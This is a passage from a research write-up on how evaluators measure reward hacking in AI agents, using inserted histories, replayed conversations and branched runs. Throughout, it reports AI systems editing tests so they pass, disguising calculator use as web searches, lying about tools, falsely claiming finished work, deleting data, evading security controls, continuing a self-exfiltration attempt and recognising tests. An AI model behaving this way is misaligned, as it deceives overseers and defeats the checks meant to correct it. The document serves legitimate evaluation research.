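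This suggests that a test using hacks the agent didn't write will overstate how often agents repair and disclose their own. An agent may recognise an inserted edit to a test as cheating and undo it, but find the same edit acceptable when it made the edit itself. This is an inference, because Khullar and colleagues measured ratings rather than what agents did next, and they didn't study long agent runs. But in one set of computer-use scenarios, models judged even actions they hadn't written more leniently when these appeared in their own turn, so an inserted hack may get some of the same leniency.

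### Too little gaming or too much

The table lists the main ways an inserted hack can distort the measured gaming rate, and the signs an evaluator could look for.

| What the model does with the hack | Likely error | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Disowns or corrects it | Too little gaming | Repair and disclosure are more common, and come sooner, than after the model's own hacks |
| Ignores it | Too little gaming | The gaming rate matches the sham edit, and the agent never refers to the hack |
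| Continues it as a pattern | Too much gaming | New hacks copy the inserted method, although the model normally uses a different one |
| Takes it as permission | Too much gaming | The agent cites the earlier hack as accepted, and games less when a message withdraws that acceptance |

Models strongly resist objectionable text, and handwritten sentences have almost no effect on them. Both findings suggest that tests with prefilled histories may underestimate reward hacking. Vaid's finding that agents copied experimenter-written cheats much less often than cheats written by other agents is consistent with this.

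Inherited drift in the trading experiments is the clearest evidence that prefilled histories can lead to overestimates of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues point to another case in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Once that model believed it had started trying to copy itself out of its developer's control, it generally continued. Anthropic described this as the model deferring too much to a past instance of itself. If an inserted hack has the same effect, the test results will include hacking that the model would never have started.

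A high detection rate doesn't show whether a test overestimates or underestimates reward hacking. An agent that recognises an inserted hack might undo it, or might continue it because it sees the hack as part of the set-up. When given altered openings, Opus 4.5 flagged the text as foreign but still went along with it in 28% of all cases.

Both reactions can also occur in the same prefix bank. Suppose the agent corrects the hack in half of the histories and games the task in 5% of those continuations, but follows the hack in the other half and games the task in 55%. The average of 30% hides this split, but plotting the gaming rate for each prefix would show two groups. The evaluator would then need to compare both groups with the model's own hacks, because real histories can also differ this much.

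The best way to isolate the effect of authorship is to start with a run in which the agent itself hacked the task. The evaluator has another model reword the turn containing the hack, without changing the commands or the files, and samples continuations from both versions. Comparing how often the continuations repair the hack or game the task shows whether the foreign wording raises or lowers the rate of gaming. The rewording experiment with harmless preferences suggests that the difference could be small even if the model detects the change much more often. None of these studies measured gaming this way.

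### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*Thought Branches* most strongly supports using text that the tested model wrote in the same context. Instead of inserting a hack, testers can sample from the unedited history until the agent hacks on its own, then use those continuations as the new prefixes. If the astropy agent alters the easier test in 2% of continuations after its eighth rejection, 1,000 continuations will supply about 20 real hacks. If it does so in only one of every 100,000 continuations, this method is impractical.

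A model may not see even its own history as genuine after an evaluator restores it. When researchers reloaded Claude Opus 4.6's successful SWE-bench runs from logs and asked who had written them, the model denied writing most of them. It may simply tend to answer "not me", but errors in reconstructing the runs could produce the same result.

An approach that takes less compute is to insert text to which the model assigns high probability. Macar and colleagues tried this by giving an agent access to token probabilities while it composed the sentences, but these sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. A likely sentence may be a bland one that fits anywhere and changes nothing. Probabilities are still useful for excluding histories that the model would almost never write. This use differs from importance weighting, which uses probabilities to correct the final rate. On an open-weight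 model, the evaluator can also compare entropy after the inserted histories with entropy after the model's own.

Imitating the model's style can greatly reduce detection. Wang and colleagues gave each model five examples of its own normal answers and had it write the inserted text in that style. For Opus 4.5, detection fell from 34% to 6% for altered reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings and from 9% to zero for past turns. Resistance fell by less. When other models wrote the imitations in the conversation experiment, several of the tested models found them slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements, so it seems better to have the tested model write the text itself. But a convincing imitation mainly removes the signs of tampering, and the model may still react differently than it would to its own history.

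Cleaning up the formatting takes little effort. The evaluator should compare the raw requests for edited and unedited histories, because a transcript viewer can hide differences such as Inspect's tags. The evaluator should take the same care with visible reasoning blocks. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged altered reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited an unusual structure, mostly the visible reasoning tag. Its high detection rate for altered reasoning may therefore be partly due to how the researchers had to insert the text.

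Detection is also worth reporting alongside the gaming rate, but asking the model about authorship can change its behaviour. When the researchers warned Opus 4.5 in advance that some of its text might not be its own, resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. It also abandoned its own unaltered turns in 12% of cases instead of 1%. The evaluator should therefore ask about authorship in a separate branch from the same prefix, and leave the question out of the continuations that measure gaming. Asking before the agent acts also prevents it from using its own later corrections as a clue. The evaluator should ask the same question, in several wordings, about histories the model did write, to measure how often it disowns its own text.

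Discarding the prefixes that the model disowns could make the estimated gaming rate less accurate. Suppose the agent disowns 40% of the inserted hacks and games the task in 10% of continuations from those prefixes, compared with 40% from the others. The overall rate is 28%, and discarding the disowned prefixes raises it to 40%. But the agent may disown mainly the most blatant hacks, or mainly those that followed many failures, in which case the remaining prefixes would represent a different mix of late states and 40% could be further from the truth than 28%. Reporting both groups separately avoids having to choose between the two rates, and comparing them with the model's own hacks, even if there are only a few, can show which group those hacks resemble.

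## Replays checked against real rates

An evaluator can check a forecast made from prefixes by counting how often the model then behaves as predicted. Researchers at OpenAI have done this for ordinary chats, and EleutherAI has done it for cheating on programming problems. Neither started from late states in long agent runs, but their results give some idea of how accurate such forecasts are and where they go wrong.

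### Replaying chats before a release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI uses old conversations to test a new model before release. OpenAI picks random user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic and deletes everything that came after them in each conversation. The new model then writes the next response, and a grader model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tools. The share of flagged responses is the forecast, which OpenAI checks after release by running the same grader on the new model's real responses.

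The researchers compared forecasts with real rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at its real rates, and worked out the other forecasts in retrospect.

When a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), all involving disallowed content such as hate or extremism. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13. Three of its six misses were ties on extremism, where it found no violations by either model. With deception and other misaligned behaviour included, the replays were right for 84% of the large changes. For smaller changes in disallowed content, they were right in only 8 of 14 cases. Evaluators don't know before a release which changes will be large, so the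 92% figure overstates how far they can trust a forecast.

The replays also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. Rates often change little between models, so repeating the previous model's rates can be about as accurate. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues list, the median error works out at a factor of about 1.5 both for the replays and for a naive forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's real rates. In their preregistered test, the replays did no better overall than the naive forecast (p = 0.66). The replays were closer than the naive forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

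### The one category that is gaming

OpenAI calls one of the 20 categories, *calculator hacking*, a form of reward hacking. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a web search. Nothing scores the response in a real chat, so the model presumably learned this behavior in training. The table compares its rate with those of other categories from the GPT-5.4 forecast, in cases per 100,000 responses.

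| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was the least accurate, too low by a factor of 21. The replays predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's real rate, but the rate tripled. They predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, so tool use alone doesn't explain the error in the calculator hacking forecast.

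The replays were more useful for discovering calculator hacking than for measuring it. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of the replays would have caught it before that model's release. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

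### Where the errors come from

To separate the sources of error, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the kind of prefix are then the same as in real use, so any gap between the replayed and real rates must come from the replay software or chance. The difference between this replay and the one on GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of using an older model's prefixes.

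The software caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that their software sampled responses differently from ChatGPT, a fault they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can also offset each other, as the wrong shares and the wrong behaviour did in the earlier three-state example.

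Foreign prefixes caused an error of at most a factor of 2.5, which is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are close relatives, real users wrote half of every conversation, and the new model added only one response. Foreign history had a far larger effect in the trading experiments, where agents inherited thirty steps from a much weaker model. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of authorship from that of timing, because people may have asked GPT-5.2 for different things a few months earlier. It therefore combines an error in the state weights with an error in behaviour within a state.

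For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers conclude that prefixes from the most recent weeks would probably have given better forecasts.

Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, so the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, which is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for such old prefixes. Large misses pull both averages above their medians.

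However, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which analysed the same public data with more models, found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agent work as in the others. Those six include calculator hacking and lying about tools. A few extreme misses probably explain that ratio, since 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations used had no more than two user messages, so the data contain hardly anything like a late state. Even so, the replays produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

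Real conversations have a clear advantage over invented tasks because models seldom take them for tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It gave that label to every transcript from a set of reward-hacking tests that included impossible coding tasks. In 76% of those tests, the model's reasoning touched on how someone would grade or oversee it, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

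### From one response to a long run

A chat replay ends after one response, so the new model's choices never lead it into a situation outside the old conversation. In a long episode, every step changes the starting point for the next. *SAPD* (2026), which trains agents on single responses to recorded histories, makes the same distinction. The responses come from the current model, but the histories don't cover the situations that model would create.

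Small errors can therefore multiply. In the earlier astropy example, the agent reached the test edit in four stages with a combined probability of 0.5%. If a replay overstates the chance of each stage by 1.5 times, the typical error for a single response, the estimate is 2.5%, five times too high. The replay also has to supply a believable result for every command the agent runs. If each result has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters, 95% of runs with five commands have no such errors, compared with only 37% of runs with a hundred.

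In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their chat forecasts. This is unsurprising when most misbehaviour depends on the user's latest message, and it is weak evidence about how a model behaves at step 180 of a coding task.

They also tried the method on agents, using about 120,000 recorded runs by OpenAI employees in Codex, the company's coding tool. A single turn here can contain many tool calls, so replaying the last turn means replaying a stretch of work. A language model simulated the tools, with several aids:

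- the original run, including any tool failures in it
- a container with the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

When the simulator had all of these aids, a GPT-5.4 judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side picked the simulated one as real in 49.5% of cases, up from 11.6% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge. In OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model served as judge and picked the simulated run 42% of the time. A simulated run can also look realistic and still influence the agent's behavior. The original run helps predict a command's result only while the new model follows roughly the same path, and an agent that starts to tamper with a test has usually left that path.

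Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own Codex runs gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. OpenAI now compares an old model with a new one by replaying both from the same prefixes, so a fault in the simulator should affect both. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, both models had a 0.01% rate of misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level. At that rate, 100,000 replays would contain only about ten cases.

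The GPT-5.6 card comes closest to a check of agent forecasts. Starting from the same prefixes, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions at this severity level, such as deleting data and evading security controls, than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. It also observed the model cheating on tasks, but it gives no separate rate for gaming or for late steps. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier chat forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation.

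According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with over 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI published the card on the day the rollout began, so this figure was still a forecast for outside users.

### Making a rare hack more likely

EleutherAI's study measured reward hacking itself. Its early importance-weighted estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but its way of producing prefills, called *reasoning interpolation*, is still worth a closer look. Text that pushes a model towards cheating is usually text the model would hardly ever write, and the method tries to find text that is both likely and effective:

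1. Train a copy of the tested model on programming problems paired with cheating solutions, with no reasoning in between.
2. Let this copy, the *donor*, reason before it answers. It still cheats in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually reveals the plan.
3. Use the first words of that reasoning as a prefill for the tested model.

The donor should still reason much like the original model because the training contains no reasoning, and the measurements support this. At the first saved point, ten-word openings from the donor led the tested model to cheat 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.0% for openings from a donor of another model family and 0.5% for openings from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A typical donor opening was also about 3,000 times as probable under the tested model as one of Claude's. Lengthening the openings to 100 words raised the cheating rate to 18.6%, but longer openings were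 also far less probable, which makes the importance weights more erratic.

The early estimates missed the many cheats that grew out of innocent reasoning. EleutherAI's estimates were also often based on only one to ten successful cheats, with very unequal weights. The estimates came closer to the true rates as the tested model began to cheat on purpose. By the fifth checkpoint, 83% of real cheats had exploit-related words in their reasoning, and the estimate had risen to about a fifth of the true rate. For four mostly complicated exploits, which a model is less likely to stumble on, the estimate was close as soon as real cases appeared (0.08% against 0.10%), but at the next checkpoint it was again about five times too low.

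The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. EleutherAI used estimates from the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would eventually exceed a 10% cheating rate. The slope of the estimates perfectly separated the 6 types that did from the 10 that didn't. When Claude wrote the openings, the same method did no better than chance.

This test was easy because eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mainly had to recognise which model was learning to cheat. The donor had also trained on the same exploits that EleutherAI wanted to predict, whereas a developer may not know what form the next hack will take. The result suggests that a late-state test using a set of announced cheats could detect a growing willingness to cheat on purpose but miss most of the actual gaming.

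### Comparing branches with full runs

No published study appears to have compared a model's gaming rate in branches from late states with its rate in full runs of the same tasks. Tian and colleagues followed their models into complete runs, but measured task scores there rather than gaming rates. An experiment could make this comparison using the astropy set-up with many different tasks.

The evaluator lets the model complete full runs and saves the complete state at every rejection. A random half of the runs is used to measure the reference rate. Among runs in which the agent is still honest at the eighth rejection, this is the share in which it games the task within the next twenty steps. The other half supplies prefixes. The evaluator then compares four groups over the same twenty steps, with the same agent software and scoring.

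| Group | Who produced the history | Likely cause if its rate differs from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Full runs | The tested model, without a restart | – |
| Own prefixes | The tested model, in the other half of the runs | Something missing from the restored state |
| Another model's prefixes | A different model | The foreign text, or different attempts behind the same number of failures |
| Invented prefixes | The evaluator, who applies each fix and runs the tests | Attempts that are too tidy or too sensible |

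The histories have to match on the task, the step and the number of failures. Matching on the task excludes any task on which one of the two models never reaches an honest eighth rejection. The evaluator should therefore recalculate the full-run rate for the remaining tasks, so that the foreign prefixes are compared with a reference rate from the same set.

ImpossibleBench is a natural choice because it has hundreds of tasks and needs no judge. Desai and colleagues logged 1,300 much longer runs, but on only 20 tasks. If runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,300 runs would provide about as much information as 64 independent runs.

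Models easily recognise impossible tasks as tests, so agreement between the two kinds of run on those tasks wouldn't show that either predicts behaviour in real use. Repeating the experiment with tasks that have an honest solution would help. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, is one option. In 43% of the 681 runs that both of its judges classed as reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. The games that Roth and colleagues built are another option.

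#### Absolute rates

Suppose the agent games the task in 10% of full runs after the eighth rejection but in only 5% of branches. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs n independent samples in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² / 0.05² ≈ 435

The 0.075 is the average of the two rates. The samples count as independent only if they come from different runs and, ideally, different tasks. With five continuations per prefix and a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator would need about 960 continuations from 192 prefixes.

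Failing to find a difference does not show that two rates agree. Showing that two rates of about 10% are within 5 percentage points of each other takes about 620 independent samples per group, for the same 80% chance of success.

#### The slope over the episode

A branched test could misestimate the level of gaming but still correctly measure how much it rises. The evaluator therefore also branches after the first and fourth rejections and compares the increase between them with the increase in full runs. This comparison needs more samples because it involves four uncertain rates. If gaming rises from 5% to 15% in full runs but only from 5% to 10% in branches, detecting the difference takes about 980 independent samples at each point. Using the same runs for the early and late measurements may reduce that number.

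#### The ranking of models

A developer who only wants to choose between two versions of a model needs the test to rank them correctly. To check this, the evaluator repeats the experiment with, say, six models, each with and without a countermeasure such as *BAITBENCH*'s prompt about the validity of the method. The branched tests should rank the models in the same order as the full runs and show the same direction of effect from the countermeasure on each model.

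A ranking is unreliable when the models' true rates are close, even if the test is perfect. With 435 samples each, models with true rates of 5% and 10% almost always come out in the right order, but models at 5% and 6% do so only about three times in four. The test shouldn't be marked down for misordering models that the full runs can't separate.

The countermeasure also requires two prefix banks, one collected before it was applied and one collected after. If only the new bank gives the right ranking, the developer has to collect new prefixes for every version, which removes much of the saving expected from branching.

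#### Cost and order of work

The reference runs use most of the compute. If a third of full runs reach an eighth rejection honestly, collecting 435 visits to that point takes about 1,300 runs, and six models in two conditions would need over 15,000. It makes sense to start with one model and its own prefixes. If these don't reproduce the full-run rate, the evaluator has to repair the restored state before interpreting results from invented histories or histories from other models.

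The evaluator should also record the forecasts from the branches before counting any gaming in the reference runs. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, which let them show how a later correction changed the result. With the registered forecasts and baselines, the replays beat the naive forecast in 12 of 20 categories and did slightly better on average. After the researchers corrected a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate, the replays won in 11 categories and did slightly worse on average.
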